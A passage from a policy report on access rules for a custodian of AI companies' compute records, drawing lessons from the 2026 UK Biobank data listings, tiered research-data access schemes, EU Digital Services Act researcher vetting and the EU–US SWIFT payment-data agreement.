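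Two tables that are each safe to release can also reveal a firm's data when combined. With p at 10, the total for all four firms passes, and so does a total of 40 million for B, C and D, because the remainder of 4 million is more than 10% of B's 30 million. If one researcher publishes the first total and another publishes the second, anyone can subtract the second from the first and get A's exact 60 million. Checkers therefore need a record of everything the custodian has released.

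Health researchers usually merge a risky cell with a neighbouring group. This often won't work for compute, because there are so few large developers that one or two will dominate many of the totals researchers most want. Replacing monthly totals with annual ones hides when a training run happened, but it doesn't fix the p-percent problem if each firm's share stays the same, because the remainder is still the same fraction of the largest firm's use. Splitting the total by kind of work will often make the problem worse, since fewer firms may contribute to each part.

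The custodian could instead publish a range. If it reported that the four firms used between 80 and 120 million chip-hours, B could conclude only that A used at most 90 million, which is 50% more than it actually used. But a range that wide might hide the growth a researcher wanted to measure. The custodian could also ask A for permission to publish the exact total, but that would give the largest company a veto over the statistics. A custodian should expect to refuse many requests that would be routine in health research.

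### The UK Biobank listings

UK Biobank ran a secure platform with no output check, which led to a serious failure in April 2026. On 14 April an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff reviewed more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered consultancy or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer records of individual participants, without their names.

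| Project linked to the listing | What the listing showed | How the data got out |
|---|---|---|
| Second Xiangya Hospital | Records on all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes | A postgraduate who was not on the project used a colleague's credentials and exported the data |
| Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, with China-Japan Union Hospital | Code for extracting protein measurements, and a screenshot of data | Unexplained: the screenshot matched this project, but the dataset the seller supplied matched one at another hospital, in Shanghai |
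| Tongji Hospital | Too little to identify the data; an extract obtained later held some health outcomes | A temporary employee who was not on the project got in through a registered researcher's account and exported the data |

The evidence for borrowed credentials covers two of the three listings and comes from the hospitals' own lead researchers, and UK Biobank had little opportunity to verify what they said. The committee also doesn't know what motivated the sellers. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought data from the listings, which Alibaba removed after the British and Chinese governments intervened. UK Biobank banned the hospitals in the table from further access.

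The weakness arose from how UK Biobank moved its researchers onto the platform. From 2012 it had let them download data to their own computers. It opened the platform to all of them in 2021, and in mid-2024 it made the platform the default and marked its own data files as non-downloadable. But researchers still had to export their results, which journals require for publication, and no person or program checked whether a "results" file contained participants' records. UK Biobank relied only on policy and training to keep those records on the platform. It believes that in all three cases someone modified the data and then exported it.

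UK Biobank's monitoring did not detect the listings. The company that runs the platform checks for unusual downloads only after they have happened. An independent risk expert who advised the committee concluded that, without the tip, UK Biobank might never have found out about them.

The lack of output checking was already known. In March, medConfidential had complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that the platform seemed to run without it and that nobody independent had assessed the platform against the Five Safes. UK Biobank had itself agreed with NHS England and the government in 2025 to keep GP records off the platform until a check was in place. It planned an automated check because it estimated that manual checking would take more than 80 full-time staff. Employing that many people would be a real cost, but waiting for the software left the rest of the data exposed.

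On 23 April UK Biobank closed the platform, stopped the analyses that were running and emailed 28,582 researchers. It expected to reopen in early May. Its first plan was to limit the size of exported files and monitor exports daily, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* (2026). The committee's report went further and ruled out reopening without an output check. A size limit would be a particularly weak control for compute records, because a year of entries for the largest training runs might fit in a small spreadsheet.

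The committee made nine recommendations, and UK Biobank's board accepted all of them.

| | Recommendation | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bring incidents to a standing committee of the board within 24 hours | The full board heard a week after the tip |
| 2 | Be ready to email or write to every participant on the same day | The last letters went out two weeks after the news broke |
| 3 | Commission an outside security review of data and systems | Hackers have attacked other health bodies, though hacking played no part here |
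| 4 | Review the whole access process, including sanctions on researchers | Some controls are technical, while others rely on contracts and reporting |
| 5 | Set up a dedicated security team to look for misuse and exposed data | Existing monitoring missed the listings |
| 6 | Make researchers delete downloaded copies, and audit whether they have | About 700 institutions had not confirmed deletion |
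| 7 | Block exports of participants' records, with manual checks first and automated ones later | Nobody checked what left the platform |
| 8 | Commission research on re-identification with other data holders | Hard evidence on the risk is scarce, and newer AI models may increase it |
| 9 | Review how much risk the board will accept | Losing data was already the highest strategic risk UK Biobank had identified |

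By 22 May, 158 of the roughly 425,000 participants whom UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing. A compute custodian that relied on voluntary contributions could not count on losses that small, because the departure of one large developer might make the whole dataset useless.

### Which of the five dimensions failed

The controls on outputs failed most clearly. HDR UK, the national institute for health data research, makes the same diagnosis in *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident*, which says the platform had strengthened "safe settings" while "safe outputs" lagged behind best practice. Under "safe outputs", UK Biobank listed its review of researchers' publications. That review can catch a careless table in a journal, but it cannot stop a file from leaving the platform.

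The "safe people" control also failed in at least two of the cases, because other people used the accounts of registered researchers whom UK Biobank had vetted and trained. The "safe settings" control failed in part, because the platform accepted the borrowed credentials and let the files out. There is no sign that the projects were improper. The protection in the data has held so far, in that UK Biobank knows of no participant who has been identified without their cooperation. PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean* warns that such assurances become weaker as datasets become easier to link.

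The incident partly supports both sides of the argument over whether the Five Safes resemble a house of cards or a graphic equaliser. One borrowed login bypassed the controls on people and much of the protection in the setting, as Culnane and colleagues would have predicted. But a competent output check would probably have caught a file with rows for 500,000 people, even after the other controls had failed.

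A user who can see records can always photograph them, even when an output check is running, and one listing displayed a screenshot. The committee therefore goes too far when it says that, once a check is running, such an incident "should no longer be possible". OpenSAFELY's design prevents such photographs because researchers never see a record on screen. This protection matters more for compute records than for health data, because a rival could learn from a single row of a compute log that a new model is in training, while a photograph of a few coded rows from UK Biobank would probably identify nobody.

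An output check also can't protect copies that researchers have already downloaded. About 1,500 institutions could download UK Biobank data before the 2024 change, and around 1,200 projects with downloaded data were still running in April 2026. Researchers had accidentally posted participants' data online dozens of times, often with their analysis code. A new custodian of compute records could avoid this by never allowing downloads for research, which is much easier than recovering the copies later.

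### Since June 2026

Outside reaction to the report was partly favourable. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought the recommendations were strong enough and that ending participant-level downloads was the most important change. On 2 July the Department of Health and Social Care published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), guidance on how holders of genetic data that the government funds should decide who gets access, including applicants from abroad. The HRA, which oversees health research ethics, says in *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) that the guidance relies on secure data environments and security measures based on the Five Safes.

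Reopening has taken much longer than UK Biobank expected. Over the summer, its chief executive announced a phased return from September and extended every project by six months (Collins, 2026, *UKB-RAP*). At first, researchers would be able to work on the platform but not take out any results. A manual output check with limited capacity would follow later in 2026, and an automated one by early 2027. In April, UK Biobank had expected the automated system around the end of 2026, but an annex to the June report puts its completion between April and June 2027.

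UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* lists three conditions for reopening the platform: outside experts have to confirm that it is secure, the public bodies that supply health records have to be satisfied, and each project and institution has to be up to date with its training, reports and deletions. In mid-September, researchers on the same forum were still asking for a reopening date.

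Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported in November that Collins had given an update on 22 October. He said an independent security firm had found that the platform met the requirements, but the government and the bodies controlling the health data had yet to approve its return. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for a meeting on 16 December, describes the dataset as reopening in stages but does not state whether any researchers are back at work. UK Biobank is not taking applications for new projects, but hopes to resume in late 2026. It will not add new linked health records, including GP records, until the security measures are in place, according to a statement that Pulse Today quotes.

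## Who may see what under tiered access?

Tiered access gives different users different levels of detail under different conditions. A trusted research environment is often the top tier, with licensed downloads and open files below it. The custodian also needs a way to decide which users belong in which tier. The UK Data Service grades each dataset, genetic databases match each request to the uses that participants agreed to, and the European Union vets researchers separately for each project.

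### Grading the dataset

The UK Data Service distributes survey, census and business data to researchers in three tiers: open, safeguarded and controlled. The owner of a dataset agrees its tier, and users must then qualify for access. The UK Data Service's *Research data handling and security guide for users* (2026) explains the conditions.

Anyone can download open data without registering. Safeguarded data don't legally count as personal data, but linking the data to another source might still identify someone. Users must therefore register, describe their project and accept a licence that forbids sharing and re-identification. Some safeguarded files contain extra detail, such as smaller geographical areas, and need a Special Licence, for which the data owner or a nominee must approve each application. Users may store these files only on their institution's systems and open them only at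 a declared address, and they must confirm in writing that they have destroyed them.

Controlled data are either personal or "particularly sensitive, commercially or otherwise". A log of AI companies' compute would fit the second description even if it named no one. Users need to be accredited, complete training, pass a test, get their project approved and have their employer sign an agreement. They then work inside the archive's secure system, and two staff members check their results. When the project ends, the archive keeps the code and deletes everything else.

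Approval usually lasts two to five years and covers one project, so a researcher has to apply again to reuse a restricted file for another study. The UK Data Service's *Types of data access* tells researchers to use controlled data only if data from a lower tier won't meet their needs.

Other archives use the same labels with different conditions. *Protecting Data*, from the CDRC, another British data centre, describes the same three tiers, but the CDRC requires basic registration even for open data and provides safeguarded data through a remote service after approving the project. A release rule for compute records would therefore have to state each tier's conditions.

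### Matching the purpose

People who give DNA to a study consent to particular uses. One group of volunteers may allow any research, while another may allow only diabetes research. A scheme that grades data by sensitivity alone would not capture this difference.

The US National Institutes of Health keeps much genetic data in a repository called dbGaP. Researchers need an approved access request for each dbGaP study they use on BioData Catalyst, a cloud platform for biomedical data. The platform's *Release Note* (2026) describes a feature that lets a program retrieve the list of controlled datasets an account may open, so the program can check permission before processing any data.

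The Data Use Ontology (DUO) makes the permitted uses themselves machine-readable. It is a standard vocabulary that the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international standards body, publishes for labelling datasets. A dataset carries a main permission and, where needed, modifiers that add conditions. These are some of the codes:

| Code | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | Permission | Any research |
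| HMB | Permission | Health, medical or biomedical research |
| DS | Permission | Research on a named disease |
| NPU | Modifier | Non-profit organisations only |
| IRB | Modifier | Ethics approval required |
| TS | Modifier | Use only for a stated period |

Suppose a dataset's codes limit it to diabetes research (DS) by not-for-profit organisations (NPU) with ethics approval (IRB). A university with ethics approval asks to study type 2 diabetes. Matching software looks up the disease in a medical catalogue, finds that type 2 is a form of diabetes and reports a match. A drug company proposing the same study fails on NPU, and a university cancer project fails on DS. An access committee can then focus on whether applicants have described their work truthfully, which the software can't check.

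Compute records could carry similar codes for statistics, audit, enforcement of a threshold and investigation of an incident, with modifiers for an expiry date or a ban on passing the records on. This would speed up routine requests and leave a list of the purposes users declared. But a competitor could declare "industry statistics" and use the results to estimate a rival's costs. In genetics, the codes follow the participants' consent. An AI company choosing codes for its own log would have every reason to pick the narrowest, so the release rule would have to set them.

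### Vetting each project

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is a closer parallel to compute records because the data belong to large companies that may not want to share them. The article applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. About 25 services qualify, including ChatGPT, which now counts as a search engine, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS.

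The law gives researchers two routes to data. They apply to the platform itself for publicly accessible data, such as public posts. They apply to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, for non-public data, such as users' recommendation histories or internal documents. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, tells applicants in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* to consider first whether public data would be enough.

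To get non-public data, researchers must belong to a research organisation, be free of commercial interests and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also disclose their funding and commit to publishing their results, according to *Verified Researchers and Data Access* from HAKOM, the Croatian regulator. The request must be necessary and proportionate for studying "systemic risks", such as threats to elections. The coordinator in the platform's home country, which is Ireland for most of the platforms, decides whether to approve it. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data. The platform can ask for amendments, and the two sides may go to mediation before any data are shared, according to *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide from the law firm Matheson.

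The European Commission adopted the detailed rules in July 2025, and the application portal opened on 28 October. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, describe the application their team filed that day. They wanted TikTok data to study paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied through the Dutch regulator, then learned that its assessment was a non-binding opinion and that the Irish regulator would decide. The Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, finding fault on five of seven points. It found that the team had not proved its members' status, partly because it sent documents in the wrong language. It also found that the team had not said enough about its independence, its security, its choice of data and periods, or how it would publish results without exposing people.

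The coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that no researcher had obtained data by then. In mid-September, Bruns wrote that the coordinators had still not approved anyone.

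The route for public data has produced more, but researchers faced inconsistent forms, stalling and poor-quality data in its first year, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14*. The Commission has since opened several proceedings over access to public data and fined X.

Almost a year without an approval is a poor start, even for a new procedure. In that time, no platform had received a request it could contest, so companies' objections may add further delay. A custodian of compute records should expect delays from both the approval process and company objections.

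### Five tiers for compute records

The table below illustrates how a custodian might divide access to compute records. No organisation has adopted it, and the retention periods are judgements. "Customer content" means what customers store or process on the chips, including their messages, code, training data and models.

| Tier | Fields shown | Permitted purpose | Place of access | Form in which results may leave | Retention |
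|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Compute per released model; shares by kind of work, as ranges | Any | Website | Free download | Permanent |
| Accredited researchers | Chip type, chip-hours, week and kind of work, with companies as codes | One approved study | Custodian's secure system, to which researchers send code | Checked totals or ranges | Code kept; other files deleted when the study ends, after five years at most |
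| Auditors | All usage fields, model and file names, and a sample of the company's own research jobs; customers as codes | Checking a company's published figures and whether its log is complete | Read-only terminal at the company or custodian | Signed opinion, error estimate and unresolved discrepancies | Working papers sealed with the custodian for three years |
| Regulators | Chip-hours, chip type and dates per named customer; single entries only for customers above a legal threshold | Enforcing the threshold or a duty to report | Custodian runs the query | List of matches | Matches until the case closes; other results for 30 days |
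| Investigators | Identified entries for named accounts, models and dates; customer content only with a warrant | One incident | Custodian's system, then a secure evidence store | Certified copy for the case | Until the last appeal ends, then confirmed destruction |

Auditors see more fields than regulators do, but they take away only an opinion and a list of problems. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their compute shares through a channel that carries penalties for misreporting, first the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later financial disclosures or regulation. Auditors would have to see enough of the log to vouch for figures that carry that liability.

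Auditors can look inside a sample of research jobs because the company owns the code and can agree to show it. The company can't give the same permission for its customers' messages, so the auditors' tier leaves those out.

Access rules also need to restrict the tools researchers use. The UK Data Service forbids users to upload data to online AI tools without written permission, partly because some vendors may keep the data or train models on them. If a researcher uploads a company's compute records, the vendor might also be that company's competitor. Tools that run entirely on the custodian's machines would avoid the problem.

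### Usage figures and customer content

Lu separates objective usage figures, such as chip-hours and training time, from customer content. Providers already record the usage figures for their own business, but they promise customers that they will limit their own access to the content.

Lu's argument for treating usage logs and content differently rests on the US Constitution. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that callers have no protected privacy in the numbers they dial, because they hand those numbers to the phone company, which records them for its own purposes. That reasoning does not extend to the contents of a call. By analogy, a government could probably obtain usage logs without breaching the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches, while encrypted content would remain protected. If a law made providers inspect customers' data, courts might treat the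 providers as government agents, and the Fourth Amendment would then apply to their searches too.

The First Amendment also limits when a government can compel speech. Courts allow compelled business disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. A report that a training run used a million chip-hours would probably qualify. A provider's opinion on whether the model could help a hacker might not. An order to write software that breaks the provider's own encryption would probably count as compelled speech.

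Courts have not decided whether encrypting data in the cloud creates a protected expectation of privacy, and Lu cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who has argued that encryption cannot create one. The legal argument also concerns the US government and would not bind a custodian elsewhere. Drawing the line in the same place still makes practical sense, because the provider has no readable content to release when customers hold their own encryption keys.

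Access requirements should therefore rise most sharply between the regulators' tier and the customer content in the investigators' tier. A regulator could obtain usage figures under a standing rule, and an investigator could obtain identified entries once an incident had opened the investigators' tier. Reading a customer's data, however, would require a judge to approve a warrant for particular material.

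Lu's line protects customers better than it protects AI companies. A named company's chip-hours are objective usage figures, but they can reveal that a new model is coming. The design therefore needs another large step in access between totals that hide individual companies and entries that name them. Only auditors, regulators and investigators can see the named entries, each for a narrow purpose.

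Some fields are hard to assign to a tier. A model or file name is only a label, but it can reveal what a customer is building, so the table withholds both from regulators. Filling in "kind of work" can require judgment, such as deciding whether a project counts as capabilities research. That judgment resembles the subjective assessments that Lu thinks a government may struggle to compel. In the table, auditors therefore test the classification, and regulators see the hours.

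Lu acknowledges that the less information regulators receive, the less useful the monitoring becomes. Regulators can tell from chip-hours how large a training run was, but not whether the resulting model is dangerous. With only usage figures, they would know which companies to question but would have to get the answers some other way.

### Combining material from several tiers

Suppose the public tier shows that a model called m5 took 30 million chip-hours to train. A researcher could write code that finds the company with a run of that size and describes the rest of its work, without needing the company's name.

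The UK Data Service has a similar problem with business data. Researchers may link records from different surveys using anonymised reference numbers, and the combined details can identify a firm. The service accepts this inside its secure system but does not release results that identify an organisation. A compute custodian should likewise assume that researchers can identify the companies, and rely on conflict-of-interest checks and the output check.

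Readers can also combine published figures across tiers. In *It does what it says on the tin*, a paper on making artificial datasets from safe tables, Raab (2026) notes that checking every combination of published tables is tedious. Raab's remedy is to coarsen every count. With a limit of 10, counts from 10 to 19 become 20, counts from 20 to 29 become 30, and so on.

This works less well for compute. Raab's example covers 51,064 heads of household in Edinburgh in 1901, so steps of 10 hide very little that a researcher would want to know. With only the four firms in the earlier example, steps large enough to hide the biggest one also hide much of the trend. Firm A used 60 million of the 100 million chip-hours, and the other three used 40 million between them. In steps of 10 million, the custodian would publish 110 million for all four and 50 million for the other three. A reader who knows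 the method can work out that A used between 50 and 70 million, which is within 17% of the true figure. Steps of 30 million would widen that range to between 30 and 90 million, but the total could then grow by almost a third, from 90 million to just under 120 million, without changing the published figure.

The same person might also use two tiers. An auditor who has read A's log could subtract A's hours from a researcher's table that is safe for other readers. The custodian could bar people from holding both roles at once and make auditors wait before applying as researchers. Auditors may still remember what they saw, so the wait should last until the figures are too old to matter.

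### When a tier is too slow

Even the middle tier of an established scheme can be slow. The UK Data Service says a Special Licence application can take a couple of months and warns students not to count on one for a dissertation with a short deadline. People who can't wait will look for another way to get the data, much as Australian agencies kept sharing data outside the national scheme. A regulator dealing with an AI incident might ask providers for a direct feed, and once it had one, it would have little reason to go back to the custodian.

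A deadline alone doesn't solve this. The Irish regulator replied to Goanta and Iamnitchi by the required deadline but refused their application. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept part of the blame, since they applied before much of the official guidance existed and prepared their application as if it were for a research grant. They advise involving lawyers, data protection officers and security staff from the beginning, which many small research groups would find difficult.

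A compute custodian could shorten the process without lowering its standards. It could accredit both people and secure systems in advance, so that staff had to assess only the purpose of each new request, and it could use codes like DUO's to separate routine requests from difficult ones. Staff could check for missing documents in the first week, so that a translation problem was not first raised in the final decision. In emergencies, the rule could allow an immediate but narrow release, such as three days of entries for one account. An overseer, who is independent of the requester and can question or block a release, would then promptly review it. Investigators would have less reason to ask for a permanent exemption.

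### When the top tier is too broad

Strict limits on researchers do little to protect a company's records if a regulator can demand all of the same records. In October 2026, TikTok, X and Meta lost a High Court challenge to data requests from Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator. They must provide "vast quantitative data" on how they moderate harmful content (Hudson, 2026, *Social media giants must provide 'vast' amounts of data to Ofcom*). A regulator may well need that much data to judge a platform's moderation, but a compute regulator with a similar power could collect the complete usage log despite the limits on its tier.

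Vague criteria can have the same effect. The US draft rule of January 2024 covered large models that could "aid or automate" malicious cyber activity, and its examples included social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). Lu notes that the rule left the Secretary of Commerce to decide which models qualified. Almost any capable language model can write a deceptive email, so the test would exclude very few. The investigators' tier should instead cover only named accounts, models and dates, which a custodian can check against the request.

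The custodian could publish how many entries it releases through each tier every year. Outsiders could then see whether most went through the investigators' tier, which is meant to be the exception. Those figures would miss any records that a regulator took directly from a company or compute provider. A custodian's own rules can't override a regulator's statutory powers, so the law that created the custodian would have to require regulators to use their tier and restrict direct demands for the same records.

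## How do SWIFT's payment records reach the US Treasury?

SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks. When someone in Brussels sends money to Istanbul, the banks use a SWIFT message to tell each other who is paying whom, and how much. The message may include names, addresses, account numbers and national identity numbers. Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began ordering SWIFT to supply these messages in bulk so it could search them for terrorists and their funders. The Treasury calls this the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program (TFTP).

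Trusted research environments mostly serve researchers, whereas the TFTP serves investigators, so it is a better guide to how regulators and investigators might use compute records. SWIFT is also a private company holding commercial records, as a compute provider would be. But SWIFT's messages mainly expose the banks' customers, while compute records mainly expose AI companies, which are better able to defend themselves.

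Until the end of 2009, SWIFT kept its messages on two identical servers, one in Europe and one in the United States, so a US order could reach every message. In January 2010 it split its network into two zones, and the Treasury lost access to the messages that SWIFT stored only in Europe. The EU and the United States negotiated an interim agreement, but the European Parliament rejected it that February, and no data moved under it, according to the European Commission (2010). The revised *Agreement on the processing and transfer of financial messaging data* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2010) took effect on 1 August 2010. It controls the records when they leave SWIFT and again when a Treasury analyst searches them.

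### The first gate: Europol checks the request

The Treasury sends SWIFT a request about once a month, with a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency. Under Article 4 of the agreement, the request must identify the data as clearly as possible, show why the Treasury needs them and be "tailored as narrowly as possible". It may not cover data on the Single Euro Payments Area, the scheme for euro transfers within Europe. If Europol finds that the request meets these conditions, it notifies SWIFT, and the request becomes binding in Europe as well as in the United States. SWIFT then sends the data directly to the Treasury and logs what it sent.

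A request specifies message types and regions. It may name suspects as evidence of a threat, but SWIFT supplies every message that matches the specified types and regions, including those of people nobody suspects.

Europol approved the first four requests. Its Joint Supervisory Body, a group of national data protection authorities that supervised the agency at the time, inspected them and reported in 2011 that they were too abstract for Europol to verify whether they met Article 4. US officials had also briefed Europol staff orally on condition that they took no notes, so the inspectors could not check what had persuaded the staff.

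The Treasury's requests have grown much longer since then. The early ones named only two suspects, both leaders of al-Qaida, and the Treasury added more names and evidence after Europol commented on the requests. The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) covers December 2018 to November 2021. In that period, Europol received 33 requests, averaging 136 pages, and took about two days to handle each.

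The requests were still hard to check despite the additional paperwork. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's institutions, examined six recent requests and interviewed the staff who verified them (EDPS, 2019). It found that Europol managed the work well and drew on its own knowledge of terrorist threats. But each request repeated most of the previous one without marking the changes, so staff could overlook something new. The Treasury also chose its message types and countries using an annual analysis that Europol had never seen, so Europol was relying on the Treasury's word for the point it was supposed to verify. No one confirmed that SWIFT and Europol had received the same document.

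Europol has never found that a request failed Article 4. This record is hard to interpret because Europol and the Treasury settle many problems beforehand. Since 2011, Europol has tried to warn the Treasury when a request will need more information, and the Treasury has generally adopted Europol's suggestions. The Treasury also removes material itself. After its 2019–2020 evaluation, it recommended dropping three jurisdictions and two message types, and adding three other jurisdictions because of racially or ethnically motivated extremism.

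Europol also has a conflict of interest. Almost half the leads from all searches go to Europol, and it asked for 52 searches of its own during the period. If it refused a Treasury request, it would cut off its own supply of intelligence. The Commission hints at this problem when it stresses that Europol's work with the Treasury on threats must stay separate from its work as verifier.

### The second gate: a reason for each search

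Once the data arrive, the Treasury keeps them apart from its other databases. Article 5 forbids data mining and automated profiling. Analysts may search only for subjects whom existing evidence links to terrorism or its financing, and they must keep each search as narrow as that evidence allows.

The software enforces part of this rule. An analyst has to enter the link to terrorism before the search will run, and the software aborts any search that might return more than 10,000 leads. It logs the analyst's identity, the time, the search terms and the justification.

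Overseers independent of the Treasury then review every search, either as it happens or within one working day. They can ask for more evidence and block a search. The European Commission appoints one overseer and SWIFT appoints the others. The US government has to agree to the Commission's choice and grant that person a security clearance, so it has some influence over who watches its analysts.

The Commission gives these figures for the three years to November 2021:

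| Outcome | Searches | Share of all searches |
|---|---|---|
| Run by analysts | 29,807 | 100% |
| Queried by overseers | 697 | 2.3% |
| Stopped at the time of the search | 22 | 0.07% |
| Blocked on later review of the log | 92 | 0.31% |

Most of the overseers' queries were routine checks. Of the 114 searches that were stopped or blocked, 51% had terms that were too broad, a misspelt name or two swapped digits in an account number. In the rest, roughly 56 searches, the subject's link to terrorism was too weak. The rule is meant to stop these searches, and without overseers the analysts would have gone ahead with them.

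A block rate of 0.38% could mean that analysts are careful or that overseers are lenient, and the figures alone don't show which. Requests from Europe allow a partial comparison. European authorities asked the Treasury to search on their behalf 508 times in the period. The overseers accepted the link to terrorism in 464 of these requests, of which 262 produced leads. The Treasury could not process the other 44, or 8.7% of the total, because they needed more evidence. The two rates are not directly comparable, because trained Treasury analysts probably prepare better searches than police forces that use the system occasionally. But the 44 cases do show that the overseers were willing to hold up requests from the European side, which had appointed one of them.

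In 92 of the 114 cases, the overseers blocked the search after it had run, so an analyst may already have read the results. The Treasury says that nobody used or passed on information from these searches unless the overseers were later satisfied. That safeguard is reasonable for payment records, since an analyst has little use for a stranger's bank transfer. It would be weaker for compute records, because a regulator's employee who has seen that a company is training a new model could later take that knowledge to a job at a rival.

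The Treasury may share only information from an individual search, and only for counter-terrorism. Recipients may use it as a lead but not as evidence in a trial, so they have to build a case from other sources, such as a bank's own records obtained through a court.

Access to the records depends on what counts as terrorism, which the agreement defines broadly. The definition covers acts that create a risk of damage to property if their apparent aim is to compel a government to do something, and it extends to anyone who funds them. IANS's *US to tighten terror finance crackdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Treasury announced it would increase its scrutiny of charities and other organisations that it accuses of supporting political terrorism. AML Intelligence lists the Office of Foreign Assets Control, which gives final approval to the requests to SWIFT, among the bodies using their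 counter-terrorism tools against domestic groups. It is unclear whether those tools include SWIFT's records. If they do, an overseer would have to decide, with little guidance from the wording, whether a protest group that damages property fits the definition.

### SWIFT's auditors and the deletion rules

SWIFT also pays independent auditors to monitor the Treasury's system daily and check whether it works as the Treasury claims. They test its security, analyse the search logs and confirm that the Treasury deletes data on time. They report to SWIFT every three months. Overseers, rather than the auditors, judge whether a search was justified.

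The Treasury must delete each message within five years of receiving it, unless a search has extracted it. The system has done this automatically since January 2018. When the Treasury stops requesting a message type or region, it also deletes any unextracted messages of that type or region that it already holds. This second rule is particularly useful because a narrower request would otherwise affect only future deliveries.

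One deletion failed in 2020. Staff had copied raw data, including a delivery from April 2015, while moving it to new storage. Auditors watched the copying but did not notice that the file would be kept past its deletion deadline. The Treasury discovered it that September, about five months late, and deleted it a week later. Analysts could not search the file, so the failure probably did no harm, but it shows that a system can delete records from its main database on schedule and still leave a copy elsewhere.

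The rules on extracted messages leave a larger gap. The agreement lets the Treasury keep these messages for as long as a specific investigation needs them and sets no final date. A message counts as extracted even if an analyst opened it for a few seconds and found nothing of interest, as happens with most of them. The Commission's team received no assurance that the Treasury ever deletes extracted messages, and the Treasury identified none for deletion in the three years. The Treasury was developing a way to return unused messages to the main database, where the five-year limit would apply. Until that works, an innocent person's payment may stay on file longer if an analyst has viewed and dismissed it than if no one had opened it.

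### The joint reviews

The agreement requires the EU and the United States to review the safeguards together regularly. They held six reviews between February 2011 and March 2022. For the sixth, the EU sent two Commission officials and two experts from data protection authorities. They visited Europol and the Treasury, questioned an overseer from each side and read a selection of classified documents.

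The team concluded that the safeguards were working. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, had reached a similar view in 2020 after a three-year review. Its chairman called the programme "thoughtfully designed". Its staff recommended clearer written guidance for analysts and a larger role for privacy experts.

These conclusions deserve some weight because both bodies saw material that outsiders cannot, but the European team's checks were limited. It examined 20 searches in detail and found no breach. If 1% of all searches had broken the rules, a random sample of 20 would still have contained no breach about four times in five. The team also could not see some classified information about the searches it sampled. The Treasury read the report before publication to identify anything secret. The Commission, which led the EU's team, had negotiated the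 agreement and defends it as valuable, so it was partly reviewing its own work.

People whose payments are in the database have not tested the safeguards either. A European can ask, through a national data protection authority, whether the Treasury has respected their rights, but the answer need not reveal whether the Treasury holds any of their data. Nobody asked during the three years. People may have been satisfied, but they have little reason to ask if they cannot find out whether an analyst has searched for them.

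The two sides agreed to hold the next review in early 2024. A limited search in December 2026 found no published report of it, though one may exist. The public figures for searches and blocks are therefore five years old. The agreement is still in use, according to *ProtectEU* (2026), a counter-terrorism plan the European Commission published in February.

### Can a bulk transfer be narrow?

Europol's supervisors objected that a programme built on bulk transfers conflicts with the rule that requests be as narrow as possible. The Commission found in 2022 that the requests were narrowly tailored. Both can be right, because they measure narrowness differently. The Commission asked whether the Treasury had left out message types and regions that produce few useful leads. The supervisors were concerned with how much data about people who aren't suspected of anything is sent to the US, and removing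 two message types does little to reduce that amount.

Outsiders cannot tell how much data that is, because the Treasury keeps the number of messages secret. It argues that detailed figures would help terrorists work out which regions and message types to avoid. It says it takes only 17% of message types, but those could be the ones banks use most.

The Commission judges whether the transfer is proportionate mainly from cases where the data helped. In Operation Ring, for instance, Spanish investigators used leads from the programme to identify people sending money to Islamic State in Syria. Such cases are good evidence that the records are useful, but not that investigators needed a bulk copy in Washington, because a search of the same records in Europe might have produced the same leads. Systematic evidence is also scarce, since Europol passed on feedback about significant leads from only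 15 of the 262 productive responses.

The Council, which represents EU governments, and the European Parliament asked for a system that would extract the relevant data in Europe (European Commission, 2013). The Commission's *A European terrorist finance tracking system (EU TFTS)* (2013) examined whether to build one, but Europe still has none. The Commission now wants an EU-wide system by 2030, but its plan is broader, also covering the proceeds of organised crime and payments within the euro area.

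The supervisors have the stronger argument about the first gate. Europol can refuse to approve a request that covers too many regions or message types, but it cannot make the Treasury ask only about suspects, because the programme is designed to collect records before anyone knows whose will matter. Most of the protection therefore comes from the second gate, which restrains the Treasury from inside the Treasury's own building.

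The agreement also leaves other routes open. It applies only to messages that SWIFT stores in the EU, and much of the programme's data comes from American sources, according to *How the US and Europe quietly share data to prevent terrorist attacks*, an article in The Hill by a member of the oversight board. In 2013, after press reports that the US National Security Agency had spied on SWIFT, the Commission sought assurances that the US was not bypassing the agreement. The Commission reported in 2022 that these assurances covered every US department and agency. The Treasury's written answer in the same document describes only the Treasury's own collection, though it adds that the United States has fully complied.

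### What a compute custodian could copy, and what it should change

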